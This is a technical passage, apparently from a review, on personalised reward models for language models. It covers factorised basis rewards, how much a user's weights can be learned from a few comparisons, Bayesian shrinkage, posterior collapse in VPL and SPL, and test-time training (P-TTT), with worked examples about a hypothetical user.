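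A basis reward can also depend on the prompt. Hanne usually chose the shorter answer but wanted a longer condolence note. A basis reward that favours brevity for practical questions and length for condolences would fit all five of her choices with one positive weight. But training will produce such a basis reward only if it helps predict the seen users' choices. If Hanne alone has this combination of tastes, her reward has to be built from the basis rewards that the other users share.

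Many of the experiments can't test whether this linear assumption holds. Bose and colleagues created simulated users by taking weighted sums of ten existing reward models, and Barreto and colleagues created theirs by adding up likes and dislikes. Both sets of users have linear rewards by construction, so a linear model should do well.

There is less evidence from real people. *One Adapts to Any*, which uses two basis rewards and a learned starting point for the weights, predicted 64.9% of unseen users' choices on PRISM. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network that adapts as a whole to each user lowered this to 63.8%. Barreto and colleagues also tried more flexible networks on their simulated users, and these did poorly with 10 comparisons per user, probably because they had too many parameters to fit. Both results suggest that a weighted sum is a sensible choice when data is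 scarce. This doesn't settle whether people's preferences really are weighted sums of shared rewards, because a simple model can predict better than a more realistic one when there is too little data to fit the realistic one.

### Do tastes stay the same?

Factorised models usually give each user one set of weights, which treats their tastes as fixed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that how much formality, detail or risk someone wants may depend on their expertise, their mood and the urgency of the matter. The basis rewards can take some of this into account when it shows in the prompt. If Hanne is in a hurry but doesn't mention it, the model cannot adjust her reward for it.

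People's choices can also drift over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected people's choices over several sessions and tested whether models trained on earlier answers became less accurate on later ones. For one group of participants, the error rate rose as more questions passed since training. This effect was statistically significant in three of four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. A model that fits someone's past choices well can therefore still become worse at predicting what they want now.

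With factorisation, updating a user's weights takes little computation, because the system only has to refit a few numbers when new comparisons arrive. Deciding which old comparisons to keep is harder. If Hanne has made only five, discarding the three oldest leaves two to fit her weights, but keeping all five may average her old and new tastes. With so few comparisons, the system also can't easily tell a change of taste from a careless click.

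### When a taste lies outside the basis rewards

Suppose the only basis rewards are brevity and detail, but a new user mainly wants humour. Two answers are equally brief and equally detailed, but only one is funny. Both answers score the same on each basis reward, so the model predicts a 50% chance that the user prefers the funny one, whatever the user's weights are. Further comparisons can't correct this, because no setting of the weights can represent the user's preference for humour.

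The fitted weights may also be misleading. If a user likes funny answers, and the funny answers in their reference set happen to be the shorter ones, the weights will favor brevity. The system will then pick short answers without jokes, and its predictions may look good until a pair comes up in which the funny answer is longer.

The same problem affects PAL, whose ideal points must lie between the prototypes. With three prototypes, PAL can only place users inside a triangle, so it has to represent anyone whose preferences fall outside by a point inside. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL won't generalise to such users and suggest adding prototypes as new people arrive. Their guarantee doesn't cover this problem, because it compares PAL with the best model of the same form, which may also serve these users badly.

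Diverse raters make the shared rewards less likely to miss a quality that a new user cares about. Kang proves that enough diversity keeps the total loss bounded, but only for a fixed set of users from whom the system keeps learning. The proof doesn't show that the qualities those users care about are enough to capture a new user's preferences.

In PReF's test with real people, Shenfeld and colleagues took the basis rewards learned from the simulated Attributes users and fitted weights for 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, using 15 comparisons each. On average, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's standard one 67% of the time. Some almost always preferred it, while others were close to indifferent. The researchers suggest that their short list of attributes may not have included anything that mattered to the second group. But with 15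 test comparisons per person, chance would also produce quite a wide spread.

Chance is an even bigger problem when researchers pick out the worst-served users after the test. In *One Adapts to Any*, the model predicts only 37.9% of choices for the worst tenth of unseen PRISM users, which is worse than guessing. Luck alone could produce a figure that low, so it doesn't show that these users' tastes lie outside the basis rewards. If the model had a 65% chance of predicting any choice correctly for every user, and each user had nine test comparisons, accuracy for the worst tenth would still be about 37%. To identify people whom the basis rewards can't describe, researchers would have to test the same users again on fresh comparisons and see whether accuracy stayed low.

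### Can anyone read a basis reward?

Barreto and colleagues describe each basis reward as a criterion people use to judge responses, and each weight as how much a user values that criterion. But training doesn't guarantee that a basis reward will match anything a person would recognise, so Hanne may not be able to look at her weights and correct any that are wrong.

Different basis rewards can produce exactly the same predictions. For example, Hanne's reward of 0.8b + 0.2d, where b is brevity and d is detail, can also be written as 0.5 × (b + d) + 0.3 × (b − d). The basis rewards are now "brevity plus detail" and "brevity minus detail", and her weights are 0.5 and 0.3, but every response gets the same score as before. No number of comparisons could reveal which version is right. PReF's penalty on large weights settles their overall scale but leaves many equivalent mixtures. For the same reason,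 the weights from two separate training runs aren't comparable, even if both runs predict equally well.

To interpret PReF's basis rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues first found the directions along which the scores of the Attributes responses vary most. For each direction, they gave GPT-4 the responses at the two extremes and asked what distinguished them. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits that the researchers had built into the data. This shows that the method can recover simple traits when the data contains them. It is weaker evidence about real comparisons, because nobody knows the right labels for those and a language model will produce a plausible label for almost any two groups of texts.

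A developer who wants readable weights can choose the reward functions in advance. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this by fine-tuning one expert language model for each of several fixed rewards. It then infers a user's weights from pairwise choices and merges the experts in those proportions. Each weight refers to a reward the developer chose, but the system can't learn a taste the developer didn't think of. As a compromise, Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made measures of qualities such as safety or factuality to the learned basis rewards. Hanne could then read and change some of her weights, but the rest would still have to be judged by how well they predict her choices.

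## How many comparisons does it take to learn one user's weights?

Even when the basis rewards are exactly right, a system has to infer a new user's weights from that user's choices. This can take many comparisons, even if there is only one weight to learn.

### One unknown weight

Suppose the basis rewards are brevity and detail, and Hanne's two weights add up to 1, so the only unknown is w, her weight on brevity. Its true value is 0.8. In every pair she sees, the brief response scores 1 point higher on brevity and 1 point lower on detail than the other response. Her reward gap between them is

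w × 1 + (1 − w) × (−1) = 2w − 1 = 0.6

The Bradley-Terry formula gives Hanne a probability of σ(0.6), or about 65%, of choosing the response that suits her better.

The system has to work backwards from her choices. If she picks the brief response in k of n comparisons, the share p̂ = k/n is an estimate of σ(2w − 1), and inverting σ gives an estimate of the weight:

ŵ = ½ × (1 + log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)))

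The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary if Hanne made a fresh set of n choices. In large samples, the standard error of log(p̂ / (1 − p̂)) is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where p is the true probability of 0.65. The estimate ŵ moves half as much, so

SE(ŵ) ≈ 1 / (2√(np(1 − p)))

Here p(1 − p) is about 0.229. After 5 comparisons, the standard error is 1 / (2√1.14), or about 0.47. After 50, it is 1 / (2√11.4), or about 0.15. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 110.

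The large-sample formula is rough at n = 5, where only six results are possible. The formula for ŵ gives 1.19 if the user chooses the brief response in four of the five comparisons and infinity if they choose it in all five, so the table limits the estimate to between 0 and 1, as LoRe does.

| Brief responses chosen out of 5 | Probability | Estimated weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 1 |
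| 4 | 31% | 1 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6% | 0 |

No set of five choices gives an estimate of exactly 0.8, the true value. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error, is 0.32. This is below 0.47 because of the limits, but a system that ignored Hanne's choices and always guessed 0.5 would be off by only 0.3.

In the bottom three rows, most of Hanne's choices point to the wrong basis reward, so the system would infer that she prefers detail. This happens 24% of the time. The risk falls to 5% with about 30 comparisons and to about 1% with 50. Finding out which quality Hanne cares about more therefore takes far fewer comparisons than measuring how much more she cares about it. Both would take fewer comparisons if the system chose more informative pairs.

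### Where the errors come from

Hanne has made few choices and each one is noisy, so this example already has two sources of error. If she always picked the response that suited her better, even five choices could never indicate the opposite of her real preference.

Real people also choose inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people picked their favourite with a fixed probability, independently each time, that probability would be 80%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In five such choices, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time, so Hanne is a harder case than these participants. But the sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the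 disagreements may not be reversals.

Collecting more comparisons averages out noise, but it may not help with the other causes of error.

One of these is that the pairs may not distinguish the basis rewards. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of choosing between two mushrooms, which shows which one someone prefers but not whether they prefer it for its colour, shape or weight. If the shorter answer in all of Hanne's pairs is also the less formal one, her choices don't show whether she prefers brevity or informality, and fifty more pairs like these wouldn't either. Peng and colleagues suggest also asking people which features mattered to them.

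A set of L weights that add up to 1 can vary in L − 1 independent directions. According to *The Missing Coefficients*, n comparisons can provide direct information about at most n of these. One of the paper's tasks uses 29 reward functions, so five comparisons leave at least 23 of the 28 directions without direct evidence.

Tastes can also vary by topic. Suppose one user picks the brief answer to all six practical questions and the detailed answer to all four personal ones, and another picks the brief answer six times out of ten with no pattern. Both get an estimated weight of 0.70. For the first user, more comparisons with the same mix of topics would only reduce the uncertainty around an average that is too low for practical questions and too high for personal ones.

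Finally, the basis rewards may be wrong. *The Missing Coefficients* proves that, under mild conditions and with enough data, its estimates converge to the weights that best predict the user's choices. These are the user's true weights only if the basis rewards and the choice formula are right. With the wrong basis rewards, a system can produce very precise estimates of weights that don't describe the user.

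### Estimating each user alone, with a single number

Lee and colleagues find two faults in how earlier factorised methods estimate weights. The first is that these methods, including LoRe and PReF, fit a new user's weights to that person's choices alone. If Hanne picks the brief response four times out of five, LoRe's best-fitting weight is 1, even if none of a thousand seen users has a weight above 0.9. PReF's penalty on large weights makes extreme estimates less likely, but it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the values common among users.

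The other fault is that the result is a point estimate. Suppose that Hanne picks the brief response in 3 of 5 comparisons, and another user, Omar, picks it in 30 of 50. Both shares are 60%, so both estimated weights are 0.70. The standard error is about 0.46 for Hanne and 0.14 for Omar. Within two standard errors, Hanne's weight could be anything from 0 to 1, while Omar's is probably above 0.4. A system that stores only the 0.70 makes the same predictions for both users with the same confidence, so it has no basis for asking Hanne another question before relying on her estimate.

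Confidence in a user's weights should depend on how consistent their choices are as well as how many comparisons they have made. Lee and colleagues' own method keeps a probability distribution for each user, and they illustrate it with four people from PRISM. Two of them chose consistently, and the estimate was less certain for the one with 3 comparisons than for the one with 19. The other two had 10 comparisons each, and the estimate was less certain for the person whose choices were spread over five styles than for the one who mostly chose between two styles.

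### Pulling estimates towards the population

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over a user's weights before the system has seen any of their choices. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible set of weights by the probability of the observed choices given those weights. It then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

Suppose the seen users' brevity weights follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. If we treat the evidence from a new user's choices as a bell curve too, the mean of the posterior is an average of the prior mean and the user's own estimate:

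posterior mean = (prior mean / s² + ŵ / SE²) / (1/s² + 1/SE²)

where s is the prior's standard deviation. The prior mean counts with weight 1/0.2² = 25. Hanne's estimate of 0.70 counts with weight 1/0.456², or about 4.8, and Omar's with ten times that. The posterior mean is therefore 0.53 for Hanne and 0.63 for Omar. Statisticians call this pull towards the prior mean shrinkage, and it weakens as a user makes more choices. The posterior also has a standard deviation, which is 0.18 for Hanne and 0.12 for Omar. Hanne's is barely below the 0.2 that the system started with, so it has learned very little from her five choices.

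The table shows how shrinkage changes the typical error after five comparisons for users with different true weights. The figures come from applying Bayes' rule directly to the choices, without approximating the evidence with a bell curve.

| True weight on brevity | Typical error without the prior | Typical error with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

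Someone with average tastes benefits a lot, and someone like Hanne benefits a little. A person who cares only about brevity is worse off, because the system treats their unusual choices mostly as noise.

With a prior mean of 0.5, shrinkage never moves an estimate across 0.5, so Hanne's risk of being taken for someone who prefers detail stays at 24%. If the population leans towards brevity, with a mean of 0.6, the system concludes that she prefers brevity even when she picks only two brief responses out of five, and her risk falls to 6%. But for a user whose true brevity weight is 0.2, the risk of being taken for someone who prefers brevity rises from 24% to 58%. With little data, a prior therefore brings back some of the shared model's tendency to serve typical users better than unusual ones.

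*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulates a platform that starts from the population's tastes in this way. For each prompt, the platform picks which of several language models should answer. Before any feedback, it serves whatever the average user would like best, and it updates its estimate of a user's tastes after each comparison. Across 200 simulated users, 10 comparisons per user closed 29% of the gap between that starting point and a platform that knows every user's tastes. The simulation assumes that tastes persist from one prompt to the next, so it leaves out the error caused by tastes varying between topics.

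### A posterior over many weights

Real systems have more than one weight to learn. *The Missing Coefficients* uses a method called Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which infers a posterior over all the weights, together with a number for how consistently the person chooses. It then merges its expert models in proportion to the posterior mean.

The prior gives every reward function the same expected weight, so a user who has given no feedback gets an equal merge of all the experts. With little feedback, the estimates stay close to equal weights, which may differ from the population's average. The method replaces the point estimate with a posterior, but it still estimates each user's weights without using other users' choices.

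To check the posterior's uncertainty, the researchers simulated users whose weights came from the method's own prior and whose choices followed its version of the Bradley-Terry formula. They then computed 90% intervals for each weight divided by a temperature, which is higher for people who choose less consistently. These intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, and they did so 88.9% of the time with 10 comparisons and 89.2% with 25.

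These figures show that the intervals are about as reliable as they should be when the model and prior are right, but the method may still have learned little from the comparisons. Intervals from the prior alone, which ignore the user's choices, covered the true values 89.8% and 89.9% of the time and were slightly narrower on average. In a wider set of simulations, with up to 100 comparisons and between 16 and 29 weights, the average interval for a weight was 92–100% as wide as before any feedback.

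Coverage also depends on the prior. When the researchers fitted the weights using a prior twice as concentrated around equal weights as the one that generated the users, coverage of the weights fell to between 71% and 77%. A developer with real users doesn't know the right prior, and a few comparisons per person may not be enough to correct a wrong one. But using no prior can be worse. The researchers also fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, which uses only the choices, and estimated uncertainty by refitting to resampled choices. With 10 comparisons, the resulting intervals were about 60 times as wide as the Bayesian ones, yet covered the true values only 53% of the time.

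A posterior mean can improve responses even when the intervals stay wide. The researchers had language models simulate people with different preferences and compare merged models on three tasks: summarising radiology reports, captioning images and writing stories. With as few as 10 comparisons, the merge based on the posterior mean beat an equal merge on all three tasks.

The posterior mean was also more stable than the maximum-likelihood fit. In the story task, the researchers fitted each persona's weights to three different samples of 25 comparisons and measured the distance between the results, from 0 (identical weights) to 2 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.09 for the posterior mean and 1.4 for maximum likelihood.

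More stable weights didn't always give better responses. When the weights were learned from 100 comparisons, the personas preferred the maximum-likelihood merge on every task. The Bayesian merge won 28% of decided comparisons on summaries, 45% on captions and 43% on stories. Its prior may have kept the weights too close to equal.

The researchers also tried mixing the maximum-likelihood weights with equal weights, and chose the proportions that best predicted held-out choices. With 25 comparisons per persona, the best mix for summaries was 70% equal weights. For captions and stories it was 100%, so the maximum-likelihood weights did not improve the predictions. With 100 comparisons, the share of equal weights fell to 20% for summaries, 25% for captions and 60% for stories. The best amount of shrinkage varies by task as well as by the amount of data.

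### What a diverse set of users guarantees

The calculations so far take the basis rewards as given. Kang asks how long a system takes to stop making serious mistakes when it learns both the basis rewards and the weights from many users. In each round, one of a fixed set of users arrives with a prompt, sees two or more responses and chooses one. The system then refits the basis rewards and weights to all the choices so far. Its regret in a round is the difference in value to the user between their true favourite and the response the system ranks highest.

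Suppose the system has learned a faulty version of the basis rewards. Let g be the difference between the faulty scores and the true ones for a response, and let w_u be user u's true weights. If the system has the weights right, the fault changes that user's predicted reward by w_u · g. When this is zero for everyone, the system can't detect the fault from users' choices. Kang's diversity condition requires the average of (w_u · g)², over users and responses, to stay above a fixed positive number for every fault that would cause a badly wrong recommendation even when the system's estimates of the weights are nearly right.

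A simpler sufficient condition is that the users' weights span every dimension. With six basis rewards, the group must include six users, none of whose weights are a linear combination of the others'. If everyone gives humour exactly half the weight they give brevity, the condition fails however many users there are.

When the condition holds, Kang proves that total regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds there are. When the condition fails, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would double this lower bound. For a dataset collected in advance, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only as log(1/ε).

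These results assume that rewards are weighted sums of shared basis rewards and that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to more than two responses. The possible basis rewards and weights must form a closed and bounded set. For every user, the best response to a prompt must also beat every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This last assumption is demanding for language, where changing one word may barely change how much someone likes an answer. Kang defends it as a way of ignoring differences too small for people to notice.

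The assumptions may guarantee diversity by themselves. Kang's result for fixed datasets doesn't use the diversity condition, and its proof shows that every fault serious enough to matter changes the users' choice probabilities by at least some minimum amount. If the diversity condition failed, some serious faults would change those probabilities by arbitrarily little, which would contradict the proof. The case with growing regret therefore seems to arise only when the assumptions are relaxed, for instance by allowing near-ties. Diversity would still affect how quickly a system learns, because Kang's limit on total regret rises steeply as faults have less effect on users' choices.

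The limit can also be far more than any real user would tolerate. Kang simulated 10 users and 10 basis rewards for 400,000 rounds, under three settings for how strongly the system favoured responses it already rated highly. Regret levelled off, but even in the quickest run the last wrong recommendation came in round 102,781, after each user had made about 10,000 choices.

The theorem doesn't solve the main problem for a new user with five comparisons, such as Hanne. She isn't in the fixed set of users, and she won't keep giving feedback for thousands of rounds. Even perfect basis rewards wouldn't be enough, because the worked case assumed them and still had a standard error of 0.47. The limit on total regret could also hold even if all of her first five recommendations were wrong.

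*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies a setting closer to Hanne's. Users arrive one after another from an unknown population, make a fixed number of comparisons each, and leave. The system can use their records to learn which tastes are common, which gives it a better prior for the next user, but only Hanne's own choices can show how she differs from earlier users.

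## Why do models that read a user's past choices sometimes ignore them?

Factorised models learn about a new user by searching for the weights that best explain that user's choices. Other methods skip the search and feed the reference set into a neural network, along with the response it has to score. Some use an encoder to turn the comparisons into a list of numbers, and others put the comparisons into a language model's prompt as text. In both cases, the developer trains the network on many users to predict each person's other choices, and can then run it on a new user's comparisons without further fitting.

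Giving a network a user's past choices as input is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee that they affect the score. In a factorised model, those choices determine the user's weights. When they are one input among several, training can leave them with almost no influence. The network can still predict better than chance because people often prefer the same responses.

### The swap test

A swap test can reveal whether a model ignores a user's past choices. The researcher reverses which response is marked as chosen in each reference comparison, leaves the text unchanged, and checks whether the model's predictions change.

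In Hanne's reversed record, she chose the long answers to her four practical questions and the short condolence note. In the earlier wine-stain example, her real choices turned a 1-point lead for the long answer into a 0.5-point lead for the short one, a shift of 1.5 points. If the reversed choices caused an equal shift the other way, the long answer would lead by 2.5 points, and the predicted probability that she picks the short one would fall from 62% to 8%. If it stayed at 62%, the model would not be using her choices.

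Deleting the reference set would be a weaker test because the set also contains prompts and responses, and removing that text could change a model's predictions even if the model ignores the choices.

### Variational Preference Learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced an encoder method that later papers often build on or compare against. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) scores a response in four steps:

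1. A pretrained language model turns each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding.
2. For each reference comparison, the encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen response and the other one into a single vector. An attention layer then combines the vectors from all the user's comparisons.
3. From this, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a latent vector z, which describes the user. These define a bell curve for each coordinate, so the encoder's output is an approximate posterior and not a point estimate.
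4. The system draws a z from the bell curves. A second network, the decoder, takes z and the embedding of a new response and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

The vector z plays the same role as user weights, but the decoder can combine it with the response in any way, not only as a weighted sum.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise

E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, other, z))] − β · KL(q(z | reference set) ‖ N(0, I))

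The first term is higher when the model gives a high probability to the choices the user really made. The second term is a penalty on how far the encoder's bell curves, written q, are from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how much the penalty counts. For one coordinate with mean μ and variance s², the divergence is

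½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

The penalty is 0 when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and 0.82 when the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25. It discourages the encoder from giving each training user their own extremely precise code, which would help the decoder memorise that user's choices but wouldn't help with new users.

VPL outperformed the shared reward model in its first tests on language. With the small language model GPT-2 and between two and eight reference comparisons, VPL predicted 61.5% of choices on UF-P-4, a dataset with four types of simulated user, while the shared model predicted 53.5%. On UF-P-2, which has two types, VPL predicted 74.8% and the shared model 49.8%.

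Poddar and colleagues also ran a test similar to the swap test, reversing some of the recorded choices. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter were reversed. When half were reversed, the choices no longer carried any information about the user, and VPL's accuracy fell to that of the shared model. VPL's advantage therefore came from the choices, not the text around them.

### Posterior collapse

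Kim and Kim got a very different result when they trained VPL with newer Llama models. On UF-P-4, VPL with a 3-billion-parameter model predicted 57.0% of choices, while the shared model predicted 57.1%.

To find out why, they counted the active dimensions of z, meaning those whose mean varies noticeably from one reference set to another. On UF-P-4, none of the 1,024 dimensions was active. The result was the same for all three values of β they tried, the largest 100 times the smallest, with both the 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. The encoder was giving every user practically the same description. When they replaced z with random noise from the prior, the decoder's predictions hardly changed.

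This failure is called posterior collapse, and researchers already knew it from variational autoencoders, which inspired VPL. Kim and Kim suspect two causes in preference learning. The encoder has to compress a few noisy choices between long texts into one vector, z, so its output is unstable. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict many choices without z.

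These two causes reinforce each other. While z is mostly noise, it makes predictions worse, so training reduces its influence on the decoder's output. The encoder can only improve through that influence, so once z barely affects the reward, training provides little signal for making z more informative. The KL penalty still applies, pushing every user's means towards 0 and variances towards 1. In Kim and Kim's runs, the encoder's output carried some information early in training and then drifted towards those values.

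The penalty is probably too small to have started the collapse. If all 1,024 dimensions had a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the total divergence would be about 838. Multiplying that by the smallest β, 3 × 10⁻⁷, gives a penalty of 0.00025, whereas a model that always predicts 50% has an average prediction loss of 0.69. Even a slight improvement in prediction would have outweighed the penalty, so lowering β further is unlikely to help.

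Active dimensions don't guarantee that the model uses the choices either. On UF-P-2, with the middle value of β and the smaller model, 88% of VPL's dimensions were active, but its accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for the shared model. The descriptions varied, but they may have reflected which prompts were in the reference set more than what the user liked.

The figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The shared model scored about 50% on UF-P-2 in Poddar and colleagues' test and 62% in Kim and Kim's, so the two versions of the task must differ. Kim and Kim's results show that VPL can fail completely on a similar task, but not that the original results were wrong.

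### Training with mirrored users

Kim and Kim ran the swap test on Pets, a toy dataset in which users choose between descriptions of animals, to see what a working encoder does differently. With the 8-billion-parameter model, VPL collapsed, and reversing the choices left the encoder's output unchanged. With the 3-billion-parameter model, VPL predicted 99.7% of choices, and reversing them flipped the signs of the means but left the variances almost the same. This makes sense because someone with the opposite tastes differs from the average in the opposite direction, while the reversed comparisons are just as informative as the originals.

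Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to produce this pattern. For each user, it creates a mirrored user by reversing every choice, runs the encoder on both, and adds a loss:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and μ′ are the vectors of means for the user and the mirrored user, and ℓ and ℓ′ are the logarithms of their variances. The first part of the loss reaches its maximum of 1 if the encoder outputs the same nonzero means for both users, and falls to 0 when the means point in opposite directions. The second part is 0 when the log-variances point the same way. Kim and Kim give this part less weight by setting η to 0.1.

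SPL also passes VPL's z through further transformations, so the posterior no longer has to be a bell curve. For these transformations, the encoder produces an extra output, c for the user and c′ for the mirrored user. SPL shifts z using ½(c − c′), which changes sign when c and c′ are swapped, and rescales it using ½(c + c′), which stays the same. SPL changes the decoder too, using z to scale and shift the response's embedding.

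On UF-P-4, SPL raised accuracy from 57.0% to 61.6% with the 3-billion-parameter model and from 57.1% to 62.2% with the 8-billion-parameter model. The share of active dimensions rose from zero to 82% with the smaller model and 96% with the larger one. On UF-P-2, accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point.

The mirrored-user loss contributes little by itself. Adding it to VPL gave 57.6% with the smaller model, and z still collapsed with the larger one. Removing it from the full method lowered the score by 3 points with the smaller model but only 0.1 with the larger. The swap idea still matters, because the transformations of z also use the reversed choices.

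Preventing collapse can't add information that the reference set lacks. When Kim and Kim gave the smaller model only two to four comparisons per user, SPL scored 58.1%, close to the shared model's 56.9%.

A mirrored user may also be unlike any real person. In Pets, everyone likes birds best and rabbits least, so a mirrored user likes rabbits best. If someone chose the answer naming the correct president, their mirror image would prefer the wrong name. In Kim and Kim's mathematical argument, the ideal is a complete reversal of the predictions, which is wrong for questions on which everyone agrees. In practice, the loss constrains only the encoder, so the decoder can still score the correct name higher for both users.

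### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

A language model can often pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. This is called in-context learning, and a reward model can use it to infer preferences. The system writes the user's past comparisons into the model's prompt, labels each response as chosen or rejected, and adds the new prompt and response for the model to score. This avoids compressing the user's preferences into a vector, but the labels are only a few words among several long responses.

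Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, applied the swap test to reward models of this kind. They trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user's preferences come from a different mixture of ten reward models. Each prompt contained four of the user's comparisons.

The researchers reversed the labels on some or all of the four comparisons and kept only the cases where every simulated user who fitted the new labels would choose the other response in the test pair. A model that inferred preferences correctly would therefore change its prediction every time. On average, the models changed only 14% of the predictions that were right before the reversal.

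The models did use the examples, but gained little from them outside the training data. On UF-P-2, including the examples raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for one model and from 50% to almost 100% for the other. On test pairs, the models reached only 53% and 52%.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut by relying on the text of the examples, such as the user's earlier questions, and not on which responses the user chose. Memorisation could produce this shortcut. Suppose the training data contains the same pair of responses once for each of the two types of user, with opposite choices. The two copies look identical without examples, so the model can get only one right, but adding examples makes them differ. There are about 3.9 million ways to draw four comparisons from the researchers' pool of 100, and the training data has only 7,516 items, so nearly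 every item has its own set. A model could memorise which answer goes with which set of questions without learning anything about the user's tastes. This wouldn't help with new pairs, and reversing the labels would have little effect because the questions would stay the same.

Varying the examples should make this kind of memorisation harder. Poddar and colleagues repeated each of VPL's training comparisons with four or eight different reference sets from the same user, and found this essential on their larger datasets.

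Telling the model to use the labels did not reliably work. Wang and colleagues added an instruction, during both training and testing, to pay attention to which response the user had preferred. The share of predictions that changed in the swap test rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4, where accuracy also fell from 60.5% to 58.8%. Larger models may make better use of the labels, but these experiments don't test that.

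### Using the choices to update the model

Wang and colleagues' remedy is Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT). It doesn't leave the model to work out what "chosen" and "rejected" imply, but uses the labels in a fixed rule that changes some of the model's parameters. For each reference comparison, the rule is

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

W is a parameter matrix in a layer of the language model. The vectors k⁺ and k⁻ hold the layer's activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, respectively. The vector v comes from the weights the model uses to compute its final score, and η is the step size, here 0.5. The update raises the reward of new responses whose activations resemble those of the chosen response, and lowers the reward of new responses whose activations resemble those of the rejected one.

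Every user starts from the same W, and the system applies the update once per comparison. Each update is a gradient descent step on an objective that favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The formula gives this step directly, so the system avoids backpropagation, which is the usual way to compute gradients but takes more computation. After these updates, the system can score new responses without the examples in the prompt, which made P-TTT 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the in-context method.

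If only one layer changes, the user's choices alter the reward of a new response with activations k by

c · (sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻) · k

where c is a constant. This has the same form as reward factorisation. The activations act as basis rewards, and the summed differences act as the user's weights.

For example, suppose the activations measured only brevity and detail. In each of Hanne's four practical comparisons, the response she chose was 1 point higher on brevity and 1 point lower on detail. For the condolence note, her choice was 1 point lower on brevity and 1 point higher on detail. The differences add up to 3 for brevity and −3 for detail. The short answer about the wine stain scores 2 points higher than the long one on brevity and 3 points lower on detail, so the product is 3 × 2 + (−3) × (−3) = 15. If c is 0.1, her choices move the gap by 1.5 points towards the short answer,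 as in the earlier example. Reversing all five choices changes the sign of both sums and moves the gap by 1.5 points towards the long answer.

In Wang and colleagues' swap test, 78% of P-TTT's initially correct predictions changed. The table shows P-TTT's accuracy on test pairs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
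| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

SPL beat the shared model on UF-P-4 by less than half a point in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with about 4.5 points in Kim and Kim's own test. Wang and colleagues used much smaller language models and only four comparisons per user, which may explain some of the difference.

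A high flip rate doesn't prove that a model has inferred the user's preferences correctly. In P-TTT, reversing all the labels reverses the sign of the adjustment by construction, whatever the activations measure. Wang and colleagues prove this for a single layer. The prediction then changes only if the adjustment is large enough to outweigh the model's original preference between the two responses.

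In this test, a low flip rate shows that a model has failed, but a high one shows only that the user's choices strongly influence its predictions. Suppose the activations measured only the number of commas, which has nothing to do with these users' tastes, and the adjustments were large enough to decide every prediction. Reversing all the labels would change every prediction, giving a flip rate of 100%, yet only about half the predictions would be right, by chance. Accuracy on new pairs is therefore needed to show that the influence goes in the right direction. For P-TTT, the evidence is strong on UF-P-2 and weaker on the other two datasets.

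The test also depends on simulated users, whose tastes follow known rules. A researcher can reverse a real person's recorded choices and see whether the predictions change, but nobody knows what a person with the reversed record would choose next.

### Summarising the user in words

Another way to avoid compressing the user into a vector is to describe them in ordinary language. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS). One language model writes a summary of the user, which can cover their preferences, characteristics and past conversations, and a reward model uses it to score responses. The summariser is trained with reinforcement learning while the reward model is also being trained, so each adapts to the other.

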